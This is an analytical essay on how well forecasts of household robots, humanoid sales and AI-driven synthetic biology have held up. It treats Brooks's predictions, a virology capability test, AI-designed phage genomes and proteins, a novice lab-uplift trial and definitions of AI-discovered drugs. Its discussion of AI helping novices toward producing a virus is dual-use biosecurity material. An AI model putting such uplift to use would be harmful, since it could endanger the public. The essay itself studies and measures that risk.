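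In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks argues that people often confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment. He thinks a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a finished product takes about twenty more years to spread widely if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Brooks's group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

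On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which the event would not happen. In January 2026, he reported that no one had demonstrated a home robot that could cross a cluttered home and deal with even a single step. In July, he declared two predictions for 2028 correct 18 months early because he saw no chance that anyone would beat the date.

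| Event | Brooks's date in 2018 | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab demo of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Still no demo |
| The same robot as an expensive product | Not before 2030 | May take longer |
| The same robot as an affordable product | Not before 2035 | May take longer |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Very slow progress |
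| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Correct, and much further off |
| Lab demo of a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2025 | Still no plausible demo |
| The same delivery robot in use | Not before 2028 | Correct, and much further off |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were, if anything, a little too optimistic. They were also safer than they look, because all but the one about hands give only an earliest date. A prediction of "not before 2028" is right if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Somebody who had written "not before 2100" in every row would have an equally clean record so far. The scorecard is good evidence against people who expected these robots by now, but weak evidence that Brooks knows when they will arrive.

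Brooks decides for himself whether a demonstration counts. To meet his standard for getting around a home, a robot must handle steps, clutter and narrow gaps in almost any house. He dismisses many company videos because they use wide, clear sets with nobody around. Epoch AI credits Physical Intelligence with tidying bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The two judgements are compatible because a robot can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom without being able to climb stairs.

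In January, Brooks also wrote that the robots of many humanoid companies hadn't demonstrated any practical work, which goes too far. Figure has released an uncut one-hour video of its humanoid sorting packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. CATL, a battery manufacturer, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability. Both are industrial jobs, so they are weak evidence about homes. Brooks has a commercial interest in the argument, since his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories.

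His objection to walking humanoids in homes is stronger. A humanoid needs a lot of energy to keep its balance, and when it starts to fall it has to swing a leg forward fast enough to hurt somebody. Lighter robots are less dangerous, but they can't support an elderly person. Holson has the same worry and prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base. That safer design could fail Barnett's test, though, if the test's "multi-level spaces" include stairs.

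Brooks has since made a prediction that will be harder to settle. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but says it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He sets no threshold for when it would stop being pathetic. If a robot with two-fingered grippers were doing a family's laundry every week in 2035, Brooks could still fairly say he had been right about hands, so his prediction doesn't imply that robots will be useless for housework.

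This prediction reflects a disagreement about touch. Brooks thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data and largely ignoring the forces that a physical body has to control. Physical Intelligence's success with cameras alone is evidence against him, particularly on tasks that Holson had picked because they seemed to need touch. But its robot manages to spread peanut butter only about half the time, so the question is still open. A better test would compare the same robot with and without force sensors, on the same tasks, in homes that are new to it. If the sensors made little difference, Brooks's argument would be much weaker.

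### Predictions about sales

Forecasts of what robots can do and of how many people will buy them can be wrong independently of each other. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the assumption that robots become able to do most manual work. Manufacturers would still have to build each robot, whereas a software company can copy its product. A forecaster could therefore be right about when robots will learn to do housework but far too early in predicting when most families will own one.

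In 2015 the market research firm Juniper Research forecast that robots would be in more than one in ten American households by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25, according to Robohub's *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*. Robots that do laundry or dishes certainly weren't in a tenth of American homes by 2020, so the forecast could only have come true if it counted simpler machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. Epoch AI puts the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. But anyone who took Juniper's headline to mean general household robots would have been badly misled, even if the number was right.

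Recent forecasts of humanoid robot sales differ by more than a factor of ten. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) gave a baseline forecast for 2032, and Fortune (2026) reports much higher projections by Bank of America. The market research firm Interact Analysis published production figures in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*. Its forecast for 2035 appears in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026).

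| Year | Humanoids worldwide | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fewer than 2,000 | Production |
| 2025 | More than 20,000 | Production |
| 2026 | 90,000 | Bank of America forecast |
| 2030 | 1.2 million | Bank of America forecast |
| 2032 | Just over 40,000 | RoboticsTomorrow forecast |
| 2035 | More than 700,000 | Interact Analysis forecast |

If Bank of America is right about 2026, companies will ship more than twice as many humanoids this year as RoboticsTomorrow expected in 2032. RoboticsTomorrow's sales forecast would then be seriously wrong, but that wouldn't mean the robots had become useful sooner than expected. Production rose tenfold in 2025, but Interact Analysis found that real-world use rose by just 10%, because the vast majority of the new robots went into research, data collection and similar uses. Sales figures include humanoids that laboratories buy to gather training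 data because the robots can't do the work yet.

State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes a similar mistake about investment. Its forecasters expected funding for humanoids to dry up because companies would struggle to find customers with a real use for them, but investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI counts the forecast as wrong, but thinks its doubts about deployment may still prove right. Investors were paying for what robots might do later, so they kept investing despite the shortage of useful robots in 2025.

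Some company leaders have erred in the other direction. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Bank of America forecasts that shipments will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a steady growth rate, that would total about 2.4 million robots over the five years, worldwide and for all uses. Even if every robot went to a different American home, fewer than 2% of households would have one.

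The same sum casts doubt on a forecast by Metaculus users, who estimated that 3.5 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. That is more than Bank of America's total for all purposes. Only 23 people had forecast on the question, and some may have considered how many households would want a robot without working out how many factories could build. Fortune also cites a projection that 72% of humanoid installations in 2027 will be in warehouses, car plants and other factories, and calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story".

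Most of the companies' own delivery deadlines have not yet passed. 1X, a Norwegian company, began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in late 2025 and expected to ship the first ones to American homes in 2026, according to The Robot Report (2026). Customers can buy NEO for $20,000 or rent it for about $500 a month. Epoch AI found that the robot's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous, and according to Brooks, humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes at the start of 2026 all involved remote operators. 1X could therefore meet its deadline with a robot that needs a person to steer it through the harder chores, which wouldn't satisfy Barnett's question about an autonomous household robot.

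Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, according to Fortune. In the trash demonstration that Epoch AI reviewed, Optimus picked up a bag and dropped it into a bin in a training warehouse. It did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, close it or carry it anywhere. Tesla could start selling the robot on time even if it still couldn't do these things, so a question about the sale date would give little information about the robot's ability to do housework.

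Figure's humanoid can do more in the kitchen and with laundry, but it costs $130,000, more than six times the $20,000 at which Rivière and Denain expect a large consumer market. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-built humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. Selling that robot for $20,000 would leave only about $3,000 for assembly, support and profit. Smaller robots already cost less, including the $13,500 Unitree G1, but the G1 is the robot that poured water on the leaves and floor.

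At a humanoid conference in late 2025, several founders tried to lower expectations, and the head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. Experts at the Boao Forum in March 2026 estimated that humanoids would reach the market at scale in two to ten years, Caixin Global reports. One of them called homes the ultimate goal, so humanoids that do housework may take more than ten years.

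When a survey asks only what robots could do, its forecast can come true even if nobody can afford the robots. Researchers at the University of Oxford and Ochanomizu University asked 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan about 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts thought machines could take over about 39% of the time people spend on domestic work by 2033, according to CORDIS's *Tired of cooking, cleaning and other household chores*. To score this forecast, somebody will have to decide how much time a robot saves when it does only part of a chore, such as folding T-shirts but not jeans.

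## Synthetic biology milestones and their record

In synthetic biology, researchers have to make each designed protein, gene or genome and test it in a wet lab, whereas anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), this need for lab testing is why major AI gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics.

Milestones in biology sit at four levels, which differ in what they measure and how soon anyone can know the result.

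| Level | What it measures | Typical time to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Whether AI answers written questions about biology correctly | Hours or days |
| Wet-lab result | Whether something AI designed works in a laboratory | Weeks or months |
| Measured gain | Whether people achieve more with AI than without it | A year or more |
| Product in use | Whether people buy or use something AI helped to make | Often over ten years, for a drug |

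Results at the slower levels reflect older AI. METR (2026) reports that companies launched four new frontier models during an eight-week trial. If a drug takes ten years from discovery to approval, one that goes on sale in 2027 mostly shows what AI could do in about 2017. Someone who has just become more optimistic about AI should therefore raise their forecast of 2027 test scores much more than their forecast of 2027 drug sales.

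### Matching virologists on a written test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well AI can troubleshoot problems in virology laboratories. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the test's questions rely on practical knowledge that test-takers shouldn't be able to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

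The marking partly explains such a low score. In the recommended format, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for an exactly correct answer. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 78% of the time. On a question with six statements, the chance of getting them all right is 0.78^6, or about 23%. An AI that judges 88% of statements correctly would score about 46%, twice as high as the virologist, although it is only ten percentage points more accurate on each statement.

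The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research. FRI asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a particular capability, and when respondents expected models to reach it. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test.

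*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent did not expect an AI model to match the best team of virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then measured how well teams of virologists did and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

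This was a large error, but not purely one about AI progress, because FRI ran its comparison with human teams after collecting the forecasts, so respondents also had to guess how well the virologists would do. Somebody who knew exactly what o3 could do might still have given a late date if they assumed that a team of specialists would score 80%. So far, forecasts can be scored only for capabilities that AI reached early. FRI thinks strong performance on long written questions about biological risk is probably another of these.

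The risk forecasts are harder to check. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. If AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from evading safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The first two figures imply something about the test. If one expert held both views, then

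0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *x*,

where *c* is the probability that AI would match the team by early 2026 and *x* is the risk if it didn't. Since *x* can't be negative, *c* can be at most 20%. (Medians from a group needn't fit together like one person's beliefs, so this is only a rough check.) When o3 matched the team, the same expert should have raised the risk forecast to 1.5%, unless other news pointed the other way.

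A later FRI survey suggests that people didn't do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, which FRI began planning in August 2025. AI had matched the virologists by then, but the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels weren't the same, so the later one may have thought the test less important. People can also easily say that a test result would alarm them and then decide, once AI has achieved it, that the test wasn't so informative.

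The outcome in 2028 will probably not show which figure was better. If there is no such epidemic, that outcome will have been only about 1.01 times as likely under a forecast of 0.3% as under one of 1.5% (0.997/0.985). Researchers would need decades of such forecasts, or a catastrophe, to learn much about their accuracy.

Ho and Berg think the test is more informative than the two other biology benchmarks that AI companies use most often. But they argue that a low score is better evidence than a high one. An AI that can't answer questions about laboratory problems probably can't help a novice much, while one that answers them well may still fail to help someone without practical skills or a laboratory. A forecast of when AI will match experts on the test therefore only predicts what AI will know.

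A new question about the test also needs to specify a version. SecureBio's revision of July 2026 has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. The *Beam* report used only the other 107 and warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. The human standard matters too, because on SecureBio's newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a score of just 31% is above the median for expert biologists, who answered only questions chosen to suit their expertise. SecureBio now publishes scores from nine companies' models, all tested in the same way, and reports that the best models have passed its human-expert baselines. Most questions about whether models will match experts on these tests are therefore no longer worth asking.

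### Designed genomes and proteins

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used language models trained on DNA instead of text, with a small, well-studied virus as a template. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 (around 5%) produced working viruses.

A working AI-designed bacteriophage genome would show that an AI can design a genome for a virus, but not that it can design one for a cell. The template virus has about 5,400 letters of DNA, while the smallest genome of any cell grown in a laboratory is roughly 100 times as long. If a cell's genome consisted of 100 stretches of that length, all of which had to work, the AI would have to get each one right 97% of the time for 5% of its genomes to succeed (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Real genomes don't divide so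 neatly, and an AI could copy most of a cell's genome unchanged, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that a designed cell will follow soon after a designed virus.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Such models are not usually used for this work. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to one of five targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) did so, with at least one success for every target.

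| | Bacteriophage genomes, 2025 | GPT-6.2 proteins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that worked | 16 of about 300 | 35 of 322 |
| What "worked" means | The virus infects bacteria and multiplies | The protein attaches to its target |
| Kind of AI | Models trained on DNA | A general-purpose model, with specialised ones |
| Help with the designs | People chose a template and filtered the designs | Specialised models supplied sequences and chose candidates |

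A question writer could set a minimum success rate, but a low rate isn't necessarily a problem. If each protein has an 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. It would need to test about 42 to have the same chance at the bacteriophages' 5% rate. Many laboratories could run either number of tests. The rate matters more when each test is expensive or when someone wants to compare two AI systems.

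凤凰网科技 compares the 10.9% with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The lower figure comes from 322 designs and has a standard error of only about 1.7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two teams tested their proteins separately, and some targets are much harder than others. A fair comparison would test both models on the same targets in one laboratory.

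An average success rate can also hide failures on hard targets. Suppose a question names ten targets, allows 20 designs for each, and requires at least one successful design for at least eight targets. An AI with an 11% success rate on every target would pass 93% of the time. An AI with a 20% rate on five easy targets and 2% on five hard ones has the same average, but it would pass only about 20% of the time. The question's writer should name the targets in advance so that a company can't pick easy ones.

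Success rates also mean little without a rule about how new the designs must be. In OpenAI's second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise intruders. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as treatments, 179 (66%) still attached to their targets, six times the rate in the first experiment. An AI that returned the original fragments unchanged would have scored close to 100%, so a given success rate is more impressive when the AI has to change more.

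Requiring only that a genome be "new" is far too weak, because changing one letter of a known genome would be enough. The writer could instead require that less than 95% of the sequence match any known genome, which is a common rule for deciding whether a bacteriophage belongs to a new species. On a genome of 5,400 letters, that means at least 270 differences. At least one of the 16 viruses met this requirement. The rule is still crude, because many changes to a genome don't affect how the organism works, while a few can matter a great deal.

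The human contribution is hardest to specify. People chose the targets and ran the experiments in both projects, which few forecasters would object to. Filtering is more debatable. If an AI produces 10,000 designs and a person or another program picks the best 300, the success rate depends on the selection as well as the designs. OpenAI's 10.9% covers only designs that specialised models had already selected, so the rate for everything GPT-6.2 proposed may be lower. A question about "an AI system" could count the whole combination, but one about a general-purpose model working alone could not count the first experiment, because GPT-6.2 designed the shapes and other models supplied the sequences.

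Some forecasting questions use a computer's estimate of whether a design would work instead of a laboratory test, so they resolve quickly. On one such benchmark, MotifBench, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. However, OpenAI wrote about an earlier protein model that computer tests "are often of limited value" because better scores may not mean greater usefulness.

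Some biotechnology questions with set dates are less directly about design. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, has asked about the number of new virology PhDs and about early investment in biotechnology startups between 2025 and 2026. Official statistics and investment databases can settle these questions, but the answers would hardly change if AI designed a working cell tomorrow. LEAP's first three surveys didn't ask about designed organisms either, so the bacteriophages can't be used to judge its panel's accuracy. Too few forecasts of designed genomes or proteins have been scored to show whether forecasters expect them too early or too late.

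### Novices in a laboratory

If AI knows more virology than most virologists, it might be able to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks without human guidance. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

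The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). This one-person difference is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

It is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Other results in the trial looked better for AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate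 that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant. That seems right, although the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

The shortage of successes would have been a serious problem for a forecasting question. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A question that resolved yes on a statistically significant gain would then have resolved no about two times in three, even though AI was a great help. This is the gap between a capability and its recognition, and here it has a number. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that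 AI doubled the odds and that it did nothing, and that the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm. After a "no", the probability of a doubling should fall only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 40%.

A larger trial would help, but trials are slow. METR says this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. It recommends running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker benchmarks.

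*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often scored higher still when they worked alone.

Something similar may have happened in the laboratory. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it. The models also made frequent mistakes on one of the core tasks, which beginners may not have known enough to notice. Better models could fix the mistakes without fixing the other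 problems. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, so its result is a poor guide to what novices could do with AI in December 2026.

A threshold for measured gain must also state whether the gain is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Ho and Berg found a confusing example in a written planning trial by Anthropic. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the company seemed to treat a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant extra risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic didn't say whether it did. In Active Site's trial, a fivefold gain would have meant a success rate of 33%. A few extra successes can produce a large ratio when hardly anyone succeeds without AI, but a large ratio can be impossible when beginners already do well.

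### Forecasts of the trial

Unlike most milestones in this field, the trial has forecasts from people who did not yet know the result. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
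| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. Bad luck may partly explain the first error. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 people succeeded. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for the forecasts for the AI group. At a true rate of 16%, the superforecasters' median, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people is about 0.4%. At 27%, it is roughly one in a million.

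The trial's designers were further from the actual result than the median forecaster, having planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They relaxed the threshold for one core task after the trial ended, but before they knew which results came from which group. The forecasts were therefore too high even against this easier standard.

Superforecasters came closest to the success rates and virologists did worst, with biosecurity experts in between. The groups were small, and the differences in median forecasts weren't statistically significant. But Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of finding no virologists in the top 15, though the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary and makes the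 evidence look slightly stronger than it is. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were beginners.

The virologists seem to have been more accurate about how much AI would help. The ratio of their median forecasts with and without AI was 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task, while the superforecasters' ratio was 2.0. The comparison is rough because a ratio of medians is not the median of each person's ratio, and the estimate of 1.4 is itself uncertain. Still, the virologists mostly misjudged the novices, while the other groups also seem to have overestimated AI. Asking forecasters only for the success rate with AI would not have revealed this difference.

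When 65 of the forecasters returned three months later and learned the result, their median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median forecast was higher, at 0.7%, for a hypothetical trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Having overestimated AI once, they may have corrected too far, since they expected four years of progress to add only four percentage points. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the only result in that range is exactly five successes. Even if the true rate is 7%, the chance of exactly five is only 18%, so a repeat will probably fall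 outside the range by chance. Only a success rate of perhaps 20% or more would clearly show that the forecasters had underestimated the new models.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Drugs are the products for which forecasters have given the most detailed estimates, though many drugs are small chemical molecules and belong to synthetic biology only loosely. In its second survey, LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

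| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | Similar | Similar | 45% |
| Public | Similar | Similar | 15% |

Superforecasters usually expected slightly less from AI than LEAP's experts did, so their high figure for 2040 is unusual. As a group, they gave a 25% chance that AI-discovered drugs would account for more than 70% of these sales. The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up most of the sales in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

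Some of this disagreement was about medicine. Optimists noted that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in Phase I, the first and smallest human trials, and thought AI could speed up later stages. Pessimists answered that the early candidates had done no better than average in Phase II. One wrote that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, the large final trials. On that view, 2027 was too soon for many approvals, if any.

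But panel members also differed on which drugs would count. Optimists tended to count any drug that machine learning had helped to find. One pessimist asked whether older statistical methods, which already predict drug properties quite well, would count as AI. Three published definitions differ on this.

| Source | What qualifies a drug | AI picked the target, chemists designed the molecule |
|---|---|---|
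| BCG | It comes from an "AI-native" biotech company | Counts, if the company qualifies |
| LEAP | Its discovery used AI methods available after 2022 | Unclear |
| Mantic | AI helped to generate the final molecular structure | Doesn't count |

The first definition comes from *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, an analysis by the consultancy BCG that one LEAP member took as a sign that the survey's definition was broad. Counting by company is easy, but it misses drugs that an old pharmaceutical company designs with AI and may include drugs that an AI company's chemists designed by hand. The third definition comes from Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, a copy of a Manifold question about approvals by the end of 2030. It is closer to what most people mean by an AI-designed drug, but outsiders may need a company's private records to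 apply it. It also excludes drugs based on natural molecules, so a medicine that began as one of OpenAI's redesigned antibodies might not qualify.

LEAP's wording is also a problem because, read literally, it could count almost any computer-assisted drug, since statistical methods from the 1990s were still available after 2022. FRI presumably meant methods that first became available after 2022. If development took ten years, a drug discovered with one of these methods in 2023 would reach the market in about 2033. The experts' 5% forecast for 2030 would then depend on much faster approval or a lenient judge. On the literal reading, 5% might be too low. Anyone who scores these forecasts will have to settle the definition first, and that choice could affect the result more than AI progress before 2030.

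The definition affects the 2040 forecast differently. Many optimists expected AI to become a standard tool in drug discovery by then. If every company uses it on every project, a broad definition will give a share near 100%, even if AI hasn't made drugs better or quicker to find. The superforecasters' 45% could therefore be mainly a forecast of how common AI will be in the industry.

Sales are also a noisy measure of how many drugs AI has found. Suppose five of 100 recently approved drugs are AI-discovered. If all 100 sell equally well, AI's share of sales is 5%. If one of the five sells as much as 50 ordinary drugs, the share is 36%. Several panel members thought AI might instead find treatments for rare diseases, which would help patients but hardly affect total sales.

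Forecasts about trial stages can be scored sooner. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, hosted a question from the drug company Roche about how many drug candidates Insilico Medicine would have in Phase III by 30 September 2025. Insilico uses AI to find drugs, and its leading candidate, rentosertib, had entered Phase II in 2023. The rules count a compound once even if several trials are testing it for the same disease, so a company can't raise its total by splitting a trial in two. The LEAP member's remark about Phase III, from August or September 2025, suggests that the answer was zero. One company's pipeline is a small sample, though, and a drug can enter Phase III and still fail. LEAP's forecasts can't be scored until the 2027 sales figures are published.

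## Comparing accuracy across the domains

Different people forecast the olympiad medals, the household robots and the virology test, in different years and under different rules. If the forecasts for one domain were less accurate, that domain may have been harder to predict, or its forecasters may have been less skilled. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts asked the same pool of machine learning researchers about mathematical and physical tasks, at the same time and in the same format. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces a further round from 2024.

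Each respondent got only a few of the tasks, at random, so the answers on two tasks come from different but comparable people. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give the exact wording of the 2016 tasks and the median wait for each. Counting from the survey in May and June 2016 gives these dates:

| Task | Threshold | Median wait | Date | What has happened |
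|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Not reached by February 2026, when robots took about five times as long as a person on simple items |
| Assemble LEGO | Any set, from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | Almost certainly not reached |
| Putnam competition | As well as the best human entrants | 33.8 years | 2050 | Almost certainly reached |
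| Mathematical research | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems too | 43.4 years | About 2060 | Partly reached |

The verdict on the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, is an inference from harder achievements. AI got full marks at the 2026 IMO and solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the best systems are almost certainly no worse than the best students on questions with known solutions. The LEGO verdict is an inference from furniture assembly, which Rivière and Denain still put at the early research stage in February 2026. A big LEGO set has far more parts than a table. In mathematical research, AI has proved theorems that any journal would want to publish, but nobody has shown that it can routinely decide what to prove.

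Two physical tasks missed their median dates, but each had an even chance of doing so if the forecasts were good, so both would be late by chance about a quarter of the time. The order of events is better evidence, because a group that was too optimistic about AI in general would give dates that are all too early but could still get the order right. These researchers predicted the laundry milestone 28 years before the Putnam milestone, but the Putnam milestone came first.

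How surprised should they be? Suppose each event is equally likely to happen in any year until it does, and the two are independent. If the median waits are *a* and *b*, the event with wait *b* comes first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). For laundry and the Putnam this is

5.6 / (5.6 + 33.8) = 14%.

By this rough measure, the researchers' median forecasts implied about a one in seven chance of the reversal. That is a real forecasting error, though the medians come from only 30 answers about laundry and 45 about the Putnam.

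The 2023 round had a similar pair of forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers gave 17 years for a robot to install the electrical wiring in a new home and 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium problem was solved first, and the same formula had given that order a 39% chance. The date was more surprising, because OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in just under three years, and a median of 27 years gives only about a 7% chance of a solution within three. The researchers still expected laundry within ten years, although the date forecast in 2016 had already passed.

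Machine learning researchers may know more about software than about robots. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which roboticists gave a median date of 2065 for human-level machines, eight years later than the machine learning researchers did. Roboticists might also have been more cautious about laundry, but we can't tell from Walsh's question. The 2016 list has no biology tasks, so we can't make the same comparison for synthetic biology.

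### Asking for a date or for a probability

AI Impacts words every timing question in two ways and gives each version to half the respondents. In one, people estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the other, they estimate the probability that it will be reached by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Either way, the answers give three points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent person's answers would fit the same curve in both versions.

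Researchers' forecasts depend on whether they are asked for dates or probabilities. In 2023, those who gave dates put a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The effect was smaller in 2016, when a regression by Grace and colleagues found that asking for dates shortened the wait by about 29% (a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the wait, and e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71). Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years on the form may treat them as a hint about which dates are reasonable. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

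The survey analysis fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. Averaging can make a minority's view look like a shared one. If a tenth of respondents are certain that a milestone is a year away and everybody else rules it out for decades, the average curve will show a 10% chance within a year.

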